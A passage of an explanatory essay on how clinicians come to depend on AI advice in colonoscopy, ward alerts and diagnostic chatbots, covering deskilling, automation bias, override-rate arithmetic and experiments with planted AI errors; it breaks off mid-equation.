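# Clinician competence and decision-making authority as safeguards against dependence on AI advice

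## AI advice in clinical work and how dependence on it arises

AI advice is a finding, diagnosis or recommended action that an AI system gives a clinician about a particular patient. Doctors and nurses now receive it while examining a bowel, monitoring a ward or interpreting symptoms. The advice is often right, and it can draw attention to things that a tired or hurried clinician would miss. But when it is wrong, a clinician who has come to depend on it may let the error affect the patient's care, because she has stopped checking the advice or can no longer check it well.

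The usual answer is to keep a clinician in charge, which takes two safeguards. The clinician has to stay competent enough to recognise bad advice, and a named clinician has to hold decision authority, meaning the recognised power to accept, change or reject AI advice and so decide what happens to the patient. Both are needed because a doctor with decision authority will approve errors if they lack the knowledge to spot them, and a nurse who does spot an error cannot stop it without that authority. Diaz (2026) reported in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* that hospitals have begun to look for ways to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement.

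### What AI advice looks like

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Computer-aided detection (CADe) software analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that resembles a growth. The doctor still decides whether the spot is an adenoma or a harmless fold, and whether to remove it. More than 40 randomised trials have shown that the software increases the number of polyps found, according to *Computer-Aided Detection in Colonoscopy* (2026), though results from routine practice vary more. False boxes are a common complaint. The limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* reported that half of the endoscopists who answered a survey during one deployment thought the devices produced too many. The software can also miss a real growth, in which case the doctor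 has no advice to reject and must find the growth herself.

On a hospital ward, a program reads the patient's electronic record (pulse, blood pressure, laboratory results) and calculates the risk that the patient will get worse, for instance from sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When the score passes a threshold, the program alerts a nurse or doctor. Because the alert concerns something that may not have happened yet, the nurse or doctor cannot confirm it on a screen and has to examine the patient and form their own view of how the illness is likely to progress.

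A chatbot's advice can cover the whole case. Doctors can enter a patient's characteristics and symptoms into OpenEvidence, a free app for US physicians, and ask for possible explanations. It summarizes the most likely diagnoses, then lists others it labels the most important not to miss, with links to research articles. The Miami Herald's *Have a thorny medical question?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, quotes a Mississippi doctor who began by looking up facts in the app and now treats it as "a consultant, a thought partner". However, the answer can only reflect what the doctor typed, so if she overlooked a sign at the bedside, the list won't account for it, even though the links will still look solid.

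### How widely clinicians use these tools

Estimates of AI use depend heavily on what counts as AI. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, conducted in January and February 2026, 72% of 1,692 US physicians reported at least one use of AI in their practice. The headline figure of 81% includes another 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offered. The most common use was summarising research and standards of care, at 39%. Only 17% reported assistive diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. Most of the AI use in such surveys is therefore paperwork or reading, and much of it never produces advice about a patient.

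The line between looking something up and taking AI advice is blurry, though. More than half of US physicians regularly use OpenEvidence, according to the New York Times report, and by the company's own count they asked it 30 million questions in May 2026. Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says* cites an NBC News figure of about 65% of US doctors for April. Both shares are much higher than the AMA's 17%. One likely reason is that doctors who ask the app about a drug think of it as looking something up, although a literature search becomes AI advice once they enter a particular patient's details. Wyanoke Group's *New Study Finds AI Adoption Accelerating Among Health Care Providers* (2026) reports an intermediate figure from a survey by the medical publisher Healio. Of more than 600 US health professionals, 70% used AI, and 48% of those used it for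 clinical decision support, which is about a third of the whole sample.

Ward alerts come through hospital systems rather than doctors' own phones, so adoption is better measured by counting hospitals. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, found that 71% of US acute care hospitals had predictive AI in their electronic records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. The most common use was predicting the course or risks of inpatients, at 92% of adopting hospitals in 2023 and about the same share in 2024. Among hospitals that belonged to a larger system, 86% had such tools, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. These figures do not measure how often staff act on the alerts.

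Worldwide use is lower. The publisher Elsevier surveyed 2,757 doctors and nurses in 118 countries between December 2025 and February 2026 and found that 49% used an AI tool for work, according to Business Standard's *Clinicians embrace AI tools, but hospitals lag on training, governance*. Only 37% called AI tools trustworthy, and in the United States 19% did. Clinicians evidently use tools they say they do not trust, so low stated trust is weak evidence that they check what the tools produce.

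### Dependence in one decision and over months

There is nothing wrong with following good advice. Problems arise when a clinician's response no longer depends on whether the advice is correct, or when she can no longer tell whether it is. Six terms describe how this happens.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Over-reliance | Following AI advice when it is wrong and the clinician could have known better | A doctor notices a flat growth during a colonoscopy but moves on because the software draws no box. |
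| Under-reliance | Rejecting or ignoring AI advice that is right | After ten false alarms in one night, a nurse dismisses the eleventh alert, and this patient does have sepsis. |
| Automation bias | The tendency to give a machine's output more weight than the other evidence warrants | A doctor holds to a chatbot's suggestion of migraine although fever and a stiff neck point to meningitis. |
| Deskilling | Loss of a skill the clinician once had, through lack of use | After years with detection software, an endoscopist misses small growths on a day when the software is down. |
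| Never-skilling | Failure of a trainee to acquire a skill because AI did the work from the start | A resident who has always started from a chatbot's list cannot draw up a list of possible diagnoses herself. |
| Mis-skilling | Learning wrong habits from an AI system's errors | A trainee whose software keeps marking harmless folds as growths starts to take such folds for growths himself. |

Automation bias is a clinician's tendency to favour a machine's advice, whether or not the advice is right. Over-reliance is following the advice in a particular case where it is wrong. A doctor without automation bias can still over-rely on the advice because she has no time to check it. Measures to reduce over-reliance can also cause under-reliance. If a ward teaches its nurses to doubt every alert, fewer will respond to false alerts, but more will ignore true ones.

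A clinician can rely too much on AI in a single decision without having lost any skill, simply by putting in less effort while the software is running. MDedge, a medical news site, notes that some endoscopists may assume the device will help and so look less carefully for adenomas themselves. Other clinicians avoid using the software. Doctors at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston could choose whether to switch the detection system on, and did so in only half of the procedures. In a survey afterwards, 82.4% worried about too many false signals and 58.8% found the system too distracting. Leaving it off may have done patients little harm, since the system did not raise detection among endoscopists who already found many adenomas.

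Dependence that builds up over months comes from lost practice. Each time the software does the searching or the chatbot produces the list, the clinician misses a chance to practise doing it herself. Her results with the AI switched on may stay good or even improve, so the change shows only when she works without it. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reported, for example, that experienced Polish endoscopists found adenomas in a smaller share of their unaided colonoscopies after their centres introduced detection software. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, as saying, "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable."

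Trainees have fewer skills to lose than experienced doctors, but they can miss more of the practice that builds those skills. When a patient with puzzling symptoms came into the emergency department of Mount Sinai in New York one night, two medical students and a resident were consulting OpenEvidence within seconds, according to their supervising doctor in the New York Times report. They may have learned something from the answer, but they skipped trying to work out the case themselves first, which an experienced doctor has done thousands of times.

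The fast and slow kinds of dependence plausibly reinforce each other. A clinician who accepts advice without checking it gets less practice, and so becomes worse at noticing when the advice is wrong. A reminder to pay attention may be enough for a skilled doctor who has grown careless, but it does little for one who would miss the error even when checking carefully.

### How many clinicians fear losing skill

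In June 2026 Lenharo reported in *Nature* that 77% of US physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing their skills through over-reliance on AI. The figures match those in Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026), for which the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 203 doctors and 152 nurses from 11 to 14 March 2026. The margin of error is roughly six percentage points for the doctors and seven for the nurses, so the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. Wolters Kluwer sells information software to clinicians, so it has a commercial interest in how they view the reliability of AI tools.

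The question's wording matters more than the sample. The published question, "How concerned are you about deskilling?", did not specify whose skills, so a doctor who said she was concerned might have been thinking of herself, her students or the profession. In its press release, Wolters Kluwer (2026) described deskilling as growing over-reliance that reduces clinicians' skills and their ability to spot poor recommendations, which combines several of the problems in the table.

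When the AMA asked about each group separately, 70% of physicians were very or somewhat concerned that current students and residents would lose skills, 40% were concerned about their colleagues and 28% about themselves. Concern about one's own skills was higher among doctors with less than ten years in practice (35%) than among those with more than thirty (21%). So the 77% does not mean that three-quarters of doctors feel their own abilities slipping. Established skills may be safer than skills still forming, or people may just be better at seeing the risk in others, but an opinion survey cannot show which explanation is right.

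Worry is also common outside the United States. Dunker, Bergsjø and colleagues (2026), in *Is accuracy enough?*, surveyed 64 staff of Norwegian laboratories that test nerve and brain function, along with 129 patients. Of the staff, 63% feared dependence on AI or a reduced ability to diagnose without it over time, and 65% of the patients feared that staff would rely too much on the system's responses. Both groups were small and made up of volunteers (only 11% of the invited patients replied), and they were mostly judging a technology they expected but had not yet experienced.

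Some doctors think the fear will pass. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System, told Tanner that he once worried about young colleagues who had trained in keyhole and robotic surgery and did not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, they no longer need to. His point is fair for skills that a better method replaces, but it applies less well to the skill of judging advice, which clinicians need as long as the advice is sometimes wrong.

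### The four links between wrong advice and a corrected decision

To stop wrong AI advice from being followed, a clinician has to notice that it is wrong, know a better action, have the authority to take that action, and take it. The first two require competence, and the last requires competence, authority, time and courage. When all four conditions are met, the result is a correct override, in which the right action replaces the wrong advice.

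In an invented case, Mr Abbott, aged 64, arrives at an emergency department with sudden, severe chest pain. Dr Reyes types his age, symptoms and first test results into a chatbot. It ranks a heart attack as the most likely cause and recommends heparin, a drug that hinders clotting. In fact, the inner wall of his aorta, the body's main artery, has torn. Heparin could make the bleeding fatal, and he needs an urgent scan and a surgeon. Dr Reyes remembers that the pain moved to his back, measures his blood pressure in both arms and finds a large difference, a warning sign of such a tear. She withholds the heparin and orders the scan.

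The same night can go wrong at any link.

- Noticing: the chatbot's answer is the one Dr Reyes expected. She measures the pressure in one arm only, never finds the clue and gives the heparin.
- Knowing: she doubts the heart attack because the heart tracing looks too normal. But she has never seen a torn aorta and settles on a clot in the lung, for which the treatment is also heparin.
- Entitlement: she recognises the tear, but the hospital allows only the senior doctor on call to depart from its chest-pain protocol, and he is busy with another emergency. The nurse gives the heparin on schedule.
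- Acting: she has full authority, but the order screen has already filled in the heparin, cancelling it requires a written explanation, and other patients are waiting. She puts it off for a few minutes, and the nurse gives the dose in the meantime.

Mr Abbott receives the same drug each time, but the cases need very different remedies. Teaching Dr Reyes about the aorta would not have helped her against the protocol, and on the night she never found the clue, a rule giving her the final say would have made no difference.

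If each link holds nine times in ten, given that the earlier ones have held, the clinician stops 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%, of the wrong advice, and about a third gets through. Perfect authority would raise the share stopped only to 73%. If her ability to notice errors then fell to five in ten, she would stop about 40%, even with perfect authority. The numbers are made up, but with any others a strong link still cannot make up for a weak one. The calculation also leaves out wrong overrides, in which a clinician uses the same authority to replace right advice with a wrong action.

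There is little measured data on whether clinicians can recognise bad AI advice or have the authority to override it, and the survey evidence is mostly self-assessment. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 73% of clinicians were somewhat or very confident that they could tell whether an AI answer was clinically valid without consulting an outside source, but nobody tested whether they could. Only 27% knew of a published policy on generative AI at their organisation, and of those only 22% said that it set out the responsibilities of clinicians and of AI tools, which is about 6% of all the clinicians surveyed. The others may well assume that the decision is theirs, and the law often supports them, but few could cite a policy from their own employer that says so. In Norway, staff and patients strongly agreed that health personnel should keep the final decision, but 36% of the patients worried that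 staff would be unable to override the system's errors.

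## How a competent clinician catches wrong advice

Clinicians sometimes override correct advice, so the chain of four links is not enough to show whether a human check makes patients safer. That depends on how often the AI is wrong, how often the clinician corrects it, and how often she overrides it when it is right.

### When a human check helps

The AI's error rate, e, is the share of its advice that is wrong. The correct-override rate, d, is the share of wrong advice that the clinician replaces with the right action, so it counts only cases in which all four links hold. The wrong-override rate, w, is the share of right advice that she replaces with a wrong action.

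Errors then reach the patient in two ways. In a share e(1 − d) of all cases, the AI was wrong and the clinician did not put it right. In a further share (1 − e)w, the AI was right and she changed its advice for the worse. The final error rate is the sum:

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)w

If everyone simply followed the AI, the error rate would be e. The check improves on that only if

e·d > (1 − e)·w

which means that the clinician removes more errors than she introduces.

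Suppose a doctor corrects 50% of the wrong advice she gets (d) and wrongly overrides 5% of the right advice (w). The AI system she uses is wrong in 10% of cases. Among 1,000 patients, she corrects 50 of the system's 100 errors and adds 45 of her own in the 900 cases it got right. That leaves 95 wrong decisions, so the error rate falls from 10% to 9.5%. Then the hospital buys a better system, which is wrong in only 4% of cases. The same doctor now corrects 20 of its 40 errors and adds 48 of her own, which leaves 68 wrong decisions. Her patients do better than they did with the old system, but her checking raises the error rate from the new system's 4% to 6.8%.

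The doctor's overrides do as much good as harm when the system's error rate is e = w/(d + w), which for her is about 9.1%. Below that rate, trying harder to spot errors may not be enough. With the better system, she could catch all 40 errors and still do net harm by adding 48 of her own. She would have to become more reluctant to override. If she still corrected half of the errors, she would have to spoil no more than about 2% of the right advice to avoid net harm. With a system that was wrong in 1% of cases, that limit would fall to about one piece in 200.

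All this assumes that every error is equally harmful, which is rarely true in medicine. At an AI error rate of 4%, the doctor removes 20 errors and adds 48, so her check is worthwhile if the errors she removes are, on average, more than 2.4 times as harmful as those she adds. This may well be true of a radiologist if the errors she removes are mostly missed cancers and those she adds are mostly unnecessary follow-up scans. If the errors she adds are more harmful than those she removes, her check can hurt patients overall even when the system is wrong in 10% of cases.

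The formula also treats d and w as fixed, although both depend on the clinician's habits. A doctor who has not encountered an error for weeks may stop looking for one, so that d falls just as the system improves. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) similarly notes that keeping a human in the loop assumes people review AI output effectively and consistently, which they do not always do.

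### What doctors do with wrong advice

Researchers can measure these rates only if they know which advice is wrong, and the surest way to know is to plant the errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with the help of what they presented as an AI system. The radiologists graded each image on BI-RADS, the standard scale for findings in the breast, after seeing the grade the system had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

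When the suggestions were right, experience made little difference. Inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced readers graded 79.7%, 81.3% and 82.3% of the mammograms correctly. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5%. The very experienced readers caught more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the inexperienced readers, but still missed more than half. Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, an error that can send a healthy woman for further tests.

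The very experienced group had only five people, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, cautions that the figures do not apply directly to practice because the readers were responding to a simulated product. They would probably soon lose trust in a real product that was wrong in 30% of cases.

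A radiologist who knows what a tumour looks like can still miss one if she barely looks at that part of the image. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes another mammography experiment, in which readers found a median of 71% of cancers, but only 39% when the AI had wrongly suggested that there was nothing to find. They also looked less often and more briefly at those cases.

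In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied errors that an AI system had made by itself. They built CORA, a language model that searches guidelines and textbooks and shows the passages behind its answers. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answers and sources and kept or changed their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

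The published counts are enough to calculate all three rates. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions (12.5%), and the physicians ended up with the right answer in 31 of those, so d was about 34%. In the 644 decisions where CORA was right, they ended up wrong 67 times, so w was about 10%. Their final error rate was 17.4%, well below the 29.2% they had alone but above the 12.5% they would have had by accepting every answer.

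The table applies the turning-point formula to both experiments. When the advice was right, it counts any wrong final answer as a wrong override, even if the doctor just kept her first answer.

| Readers | Wrong advice corrected (d) | Right advice spoiled (w) | AI error rate above which the check helps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | 19.8% | 20.3% | 51% |
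| Moderately experienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | 24.8% | 18.7% | 43% |
| Very experienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | 45.5% | 17.7% | 28% |
| Physicians in dermatology (Chanda and colleagues) | 34% | 10% | 24% |

At these rates, none of the four groups would improve on a system that was wrong in 10% of cases. The exact percentages deserve little weight, because radiologists often differ by a grade on the same mammogram, which probably inflates w, and because a doctor in a clinic can examine the patient again, order a test or ask a colleague. Still, the second column of figures contributes at least as much as the first to the high turning point, although most discussion of automation bias concerns the first.

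### Why experience does not settle who benefits

In the mammography experiment, the more experienced readers were better at catching errors. Results in the wider literature are much more mixed. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a review of experiments with clinicians, lists nine studies in which AI helped experts and non-experts about equally, six in which it helped non-experts more, and two in which it helped experts more. Eleven studies examined how clinicians used the advice. Experts followed it less often than novices in four of them, and the other seven showed no clear relationship. In the published version of the review (2026), experts appear less prone to follow wrong advice, but only two studies support this.

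Experts can be better at resisting wrong advice and still benefit no more from the AI than less experienced clinicians. They make fewer mistakes for it to correct, and a doctor who trusts her own judgment will also resist advice that is right. Experience can therefore lead clinicians to reject more right advice as well as more wrong advice.

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) suggests how a competent clinician might catch wrong advice. In the study, 13 doctors diagnosed 100 images of the eardrum, first alone and three months later with AI predictions. The AI gave the right main diagnosis for 95 images.

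| Doctors | Right alone | Right with AI | Accepted the AI's diagnosis when it differed from their own |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 professors of otology | 78.7% | 89.7% | 65.8% |
| 5 senior residents | 65.0% | 93.8% | 84.0% |
| 5 junior residents | 54.4% | 86.6% | 79.7% |

The professors knew the most and accepted the AI's diagnosis least often, and with its help they ended up less accurate than the senior residents. They made 31 errors in 300 readings with AI. The AI misdiagnosed five images, which can account for at most 15 of the three professors' errors, so in at least 16 readings a professor gave a wrong diagnosis when the AI's was right. The junior residents did the same in at least 42 of 500 readings. The senior residents may have known enough to recognize when the AI was right, and been less attached to their first opinions than the professors were.

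There were only three professors, so the result may just as well reflect their personalities. The doctors also judged still images, taking a median of three seconds on each. The researchers had kept only images on which two ear specialists agreed, which removed the ambiguous cases where a professor's judgement might have helped most.

But endoscopists showed a similar pattern in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of Barrett's esophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Examiners disregarded correct AI advice and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first decision even though the AI agreed with it. Distrust of the AI alone can't easily explain this, and the experts may have been second-guessing themselves. Non-experts more often corrected a wrong first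 decision after receiving correct advice.

### Clinical knowledge

Clinicians develop several abilities through years of practice, but they can have one without the others. Dr Reyes used three of them when she withheld the heparin from Mr Abbott. She had the clinical knowledge that pain moving to the back can mean a torn aorta. She also knew how the AI fails. The chatbot ranks diagnoses using only what the doctor has typed, and nobody had yet typed a blood pressure from each arm. Finally, she had the personal competence to keep checking after the chatbot gave the answer she expected.

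Without clinical knowledge, the other two rarely lead to the right action. In the dermatology experiment, the physician's first answer and CORA's answer were both wrong in 44 decisions, and none of those ended with the right answer. Every physician who avoided CORA's errors had chosen the right answer before seeing its advice. The result was similar in the Barrett's study, where examiners made 55 correct decisions despite wrong AI advice and had been correct from the start in 50 of them.

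Of the 61 CORA errors that physicians failed to catch, 44 occurred when the physician had no right answer of her own. Only the other 17 were clear over-reliance, in which a physician gave up a right answer for a wrong one. A warning to be more sceptical might have prevented those 17 errors, but in the other 44 cases scepticism alone would have left the physician with her own mistake.

Doubt is more useful outside an experiment. The physicians were told not to consult colleagues or textbooks, but in practice a doctor who merely suspects that the advice is wrong can look the matter up or call a specialist. She still needs enough knowledge to become suspicious, and part of that knowledge is tacit, meaning that she can use it but cannot fully put it into words.

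### Knowing how the AI fails

A randomised trial in Pakistan gives some reason for caution about expecting doctors to catch more AI mistakes once they have been taught that AI makes them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes the trial, which recruited 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

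Physicians offered error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The first group's top diagnosis was accurate in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. These averages cover all six cases, but only three had planted errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the raw gap in reasoning scores on the cases with errors was about 23 points. Only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT at all, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read a flawed recommendation was probably even larger.

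The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have helped a good deal without helping enough, or it may not have helped at all. The use of GPT-4o, now an old model, matters little by comparison because the researchers wrote the errors and were testing the doctors.

General training teaches doctors that some AI answers will be wrong, but they need more specific knowledge to tell whether a particular answer is wrong. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with ChatGPT-5.1, trained physicians scored 7.6 points higher when they saw a reliability warning for each case.

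Error rates also differ between kinds of case. In tests by Chanda and colleagues, GPT-5 with its search function answered 93.0% of dermatology exam questions correctly. On questions drawn from case reports published after its training, it answered 80.5% correctly. Those questions had no answer options, which accounts for an unknown part of the drop. But doctors don't get answer options with real patients either, so a doctor who has heard only the first figure will underestimate e.

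A doctor also needs to know how cited sources can mislead. The dermatology physicians had to judge whether each passage CORA cited supported its answer. When CORA was wrong and the physician had started out right, she kept her right answer in 23 of 25 cases if she found no support in the passages, but in only 8 of 23 if she thought at least one of them supported CORA. The physicians were checking the sources, as doctors are usually told to do, but they did not reliably notice when a passage dealt with the right disease and drug without containing the fact needed to support the answer.

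The same judgement helped them when CORA was right. Physicians who had started out wrong accepted the correct answer in 76.9% of cases if they saw support for it, and in 34.0% if they did not. Telling doctors to ignore citations would therefore also prevent some correct decisions. The finding about wrong answers is based on 48 decisions. Nobody assigned good and bad citations at random, so the questions with convincing passages may have been harder.

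Doctors may not learn an AI system's weaknesses just by using it. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) reports experiments in which physicians decided whether to give patients a treatment, and saw both an AI classification and what happened to each patient. They struggled to learn from outcomes that contradicted the AI. Nobody had told them whether the system had passed any tests, so they may have assumed it was proven, as doctors often do when their hospital introduces something new. Learning from outcomes is even harder in ordinary practice, because the outcome may come weeks later or be seen by a different doctor.

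### Personal competence

A doctor who knows the disease and the software can still approve an error because she misjudges how sure she should be, is reluctant to disagree, or has stopped asking what the patient wants. Guarding against this takes personal competence, which researchers have measured far less than knowledge of the disease or the software.

*Augmenting medical diagnosis decisions?* (Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues, 2021) examined how physicians monitor their own reasoning and the system's. A doctor has to ask how she reached her opinion and what would change it, or she may reject good advice out of misplaced confidence. She also has to ask whether the system is likely to be right in a case like this one, or she may accept bad advice because it sounds well informed. *When AI Meets Expertise* (Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues, 2026) cites the study for the related point that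 doctors who lack confidence in a system's diagnostic ability tend to discount its recommendations and make the decision themselves.

A clinician's confidence is an unreliable guide to whether AI advice is right, because the advice itself can change that confidence. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, had eight pathologists judge 658 cases with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. With AI, their accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7% and their confidence by 9.0%, so on average the extra confidence had some basis. This does not show that they were any less confident when the AI was wrong. They also agreed with each other much more often, but two pathologists who have seen the same advice can agree because both followed it. A second opinion is therefore more useful from someone who has not seen the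 advice.

There is some evidence that clinicians have doubts when advice is wrong. In most of the experiments on this point in the published review, clinicians felt less confident in their decisions after incorrect advice, and they agreed with it less often than with correct advice. More self-confident people were less likely to follow wrong advice. But self-confidence helps only if it goes with knowledge, because a doctor who is sure of a wrong diagnosis will resist correct advice just as firmly.

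Clinicians can give in to wrong advice even when dissent seems easy. The dermatology physicians answered under pseudonyms, had no superior to offend and could keep any answer they liked, yet they dropped a right answer for CORA's wrong one in 17 of the 48 decisions in which that could happen. The share is unlikely to be lower on a ward, where a nurse may have to contradict both the software and the consultant who trusts it.

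Moral attention helps a clinician catch advice that is medically sound but wrong for the patient. Suppose an AI system recommends surgery for a woman of 84 because surgery gives her the best chance of living another five years. The estimate is accurate, but she has told a nurse that she would rather have one good year at home than risk months in hospital. A doctor who reads only the recommendation and the scan will find no error and miss that the advice is wrong for her.

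In *Deskilling dilemma*, El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026) use the term moral deskilling for a decline in ethical sensitivity and moral judgement that comes from relying too much on technology. They draw on Shannon Vallor's 2015 paper on moral skills in an age of machines. They worry that clinicians will focus on interpreting the AI's assessments instead of talking with patients, and will then fail to notice when a suggestion conflicts with a patient's interests or values.

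The mechanism is plausible, since a doctor learns what patients care about largely by asking them. However, their article is an opinion piece, and they acknowledge that there is little systematic evidence on any kind of deskilling through AI. The experiments on wrong advice don't test the mechanism either, because they used images, exam questions and written cases with answers fixed in advance. A participant could score full marks without considering what the patient wanted.

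### Doctors who stop using the tool

Most of these experiments kept the advice in front of the doctors, who can often switch it off in daily work. After a trial of CADe software in routine practice, Barkun and colleagues interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists who had used it during colonoscopies. Each interview lasted 30 to 45 minutes.

The early-career doctors welcomed the software's help in spotting growths and often responded to every box it drew, including those around tiny growths that may not matter. The mid-career doctors searched the bowel themselves and used the software as a backup. After a considerable time getting used to it, they had learned which boxes to ignore. Most of the late-career doctors had stopped using it. They found the boxes distracting and said the software rarely showed them a growth they had missed.

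Their complaint points to a problem with false alarms that the override formula leaves out. Some studies have counted 26 or 27 false alarms per colonoscopy. Dismissing one counts as correctly overriding wrong advice, so the late-career doctors were doing very well by that measure. But each dismissal takes a moment of attention away from the bowel wall. A doctor who already finds nearly everything may reasonably decide that the help is not worth the interruptions.

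She may also be wrong about how many growths she finds. With the software off, she cannot over-rely on it, but she also gets no help with the growths she misses, and she will not learn about most of them. Several late-career doctors switched it back on every few months to see whether it had improved, and still found it disruptive each time. This habit is sensible, but it tests how disruptive the software is more thoroughly than it tests how many growths the doctor misses.

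Thirteen people across three career stages are far too few to establish how endoscopists behave at each stage, and two of them were mainly researchers who did not fit the pattern. Barkun and colleagues call their findings preliminary and suggest that older doctors may find it harder to take in the stream of signals. But skill could explain the same behaviour, since the doctors with the longest careers may have had the least to gain from the software. Interviews cannot separate the two explanations. A hospital could test them better by comparing how many adenomas each doctor finds with and without the software.

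## What experience adds that the AI lacks

Experienced clinicians often say that they notice things about a patient that no software detects. If so, a hospital has reason to keep relying on their judgement even where the AI makes fewer mistakes than they do. The reason is weaker if they only weigh the same facts differently, because the next version of the software may weigh them better.

### Knowing more than one can tell

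Much of what clinicians learn from experience is tacit. The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we can know more than we can tell. People can recognise a friend's face in a crowd, for instance, but can't say which features they used. In an earlier book, Polanyi described a medical student learning to read chest X-rays. At first the student sees only the heart, the ribs and a few blotches, and the radiologist seems to be talking about things that are not there. After weeks of looking and listening, the student begins to see scars and signs of disease. The radiologist's words alone could not have taught him this, since he could understand them only once he saw what they referred to.

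Around 1980 the brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, a philosopher and an engineer, described how such skill develops. A novice nurse follows rules that require no experience, such as calling a doctor when the pulse passes a certain number. With practice she learns which details matter, and later she sees at a glance what is going on but still has to think about what to do. An expert usually sees immediately both what is going on and what to do, and finds her reasons afterwards, if at all. Clinicians still describe beginners in much the same way. Partridge, Gillespie and colleagues (2025) interviewed 30 clinicians who look for melanoma for *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, and one dermatologist said that inexperienced colleagues tend to "get stuck on one feature".

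Patricia Benner applied the Dreyfus account to nursing in *From Novice to Expert* (1984), drawing on nurses' stories about their work. In a typical story, a nurse becomes worried before the patient's vital signs change. In an invented example, a nurse has cared for Mrs Lane for three evenings after an operation. On the fourth, her pulse, temperature and blood pressure are unchanged, and the ward's software rates her risk as low. But Mrs Lane, who usually complains about dinner, has not touched it, and she answers questions a moment late. The nurse calls the doctor and can say only that Mrs Lane isn't right. Two hours later, Mrs Lane's blood pressure falls. The nurse had noticed the change by knowing how Mrs Lane normally behaved, which nobody had entered in the record.

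Nursing scholars disagree about whether such intuition deserves a central place in their profession, and some reject the concept. Gobet and Chassy, in *Expert Intuition in Nursing*, accept that it exists but explain it differently from Benner. In their theory, practice fills an expert's memory with familiar patterns, which she recognises quickly. If they are right, an AI model given the same cues and enough examples could presumably learn the patterns too. Hubert Dreyfus, however, thought that expertise depended on having a body and being involved in the situation. Under either theory, a nurse's worry can be wrong, so researchers still have to check how often it is right.

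### Missing information and better weighing

A clinician can do better than a model by noticing something that is not in its data or by weighing the same data better. In the classic example of missing data, published by the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954, a formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg will ignore the formula, however well it has predicted his evenings before.

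Information missing from the data is easy to confuse with tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words. In the broken-leg example, the formula has no data on the injury, but anyone could describe it. A radiologist may be unable to explain why an X-ray looks wrong, even though the AI has the whole image.

| | The clinician can explain it | The clinician cannot fully explain it |
| --- | --- | --- |
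| The model lacks the data | A bleeding patient mentions a blood thinner that his record does not list. | A child looks ill to the doctor, who cannot say why. |
| The model has the data | A radiologist knows that a shadow in this position is usually a crossing rib. | A radiologist senses that an X-ray is abnormal before she finds the spot. |

There is some evidence that doctors can weigh the same data better than a model, at least for some patients. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) analyses an experiment in which radiologists and competing algorithms both had only the chest X-ray. On average, their performance was statistically indistinguishable, but for some groups of X-rays the radiologists' readings could improve the algorithms' predictions.

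That kind of advantage may disappear as soon as someone trains a better model on the same images. Missing information is a stronger reason to keep human judgement, because more training can't make up for it. If two patients have identical data, every model that uses only those data must give them the same prediction, even if only one of them takes a blood thinner. A doctor who knows about the blood thinner keeps the advantage until that fact is added to the data.

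She can have useful extra information and still predict worse than the model. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, show this with a simple equation:

Y = X + U + chance

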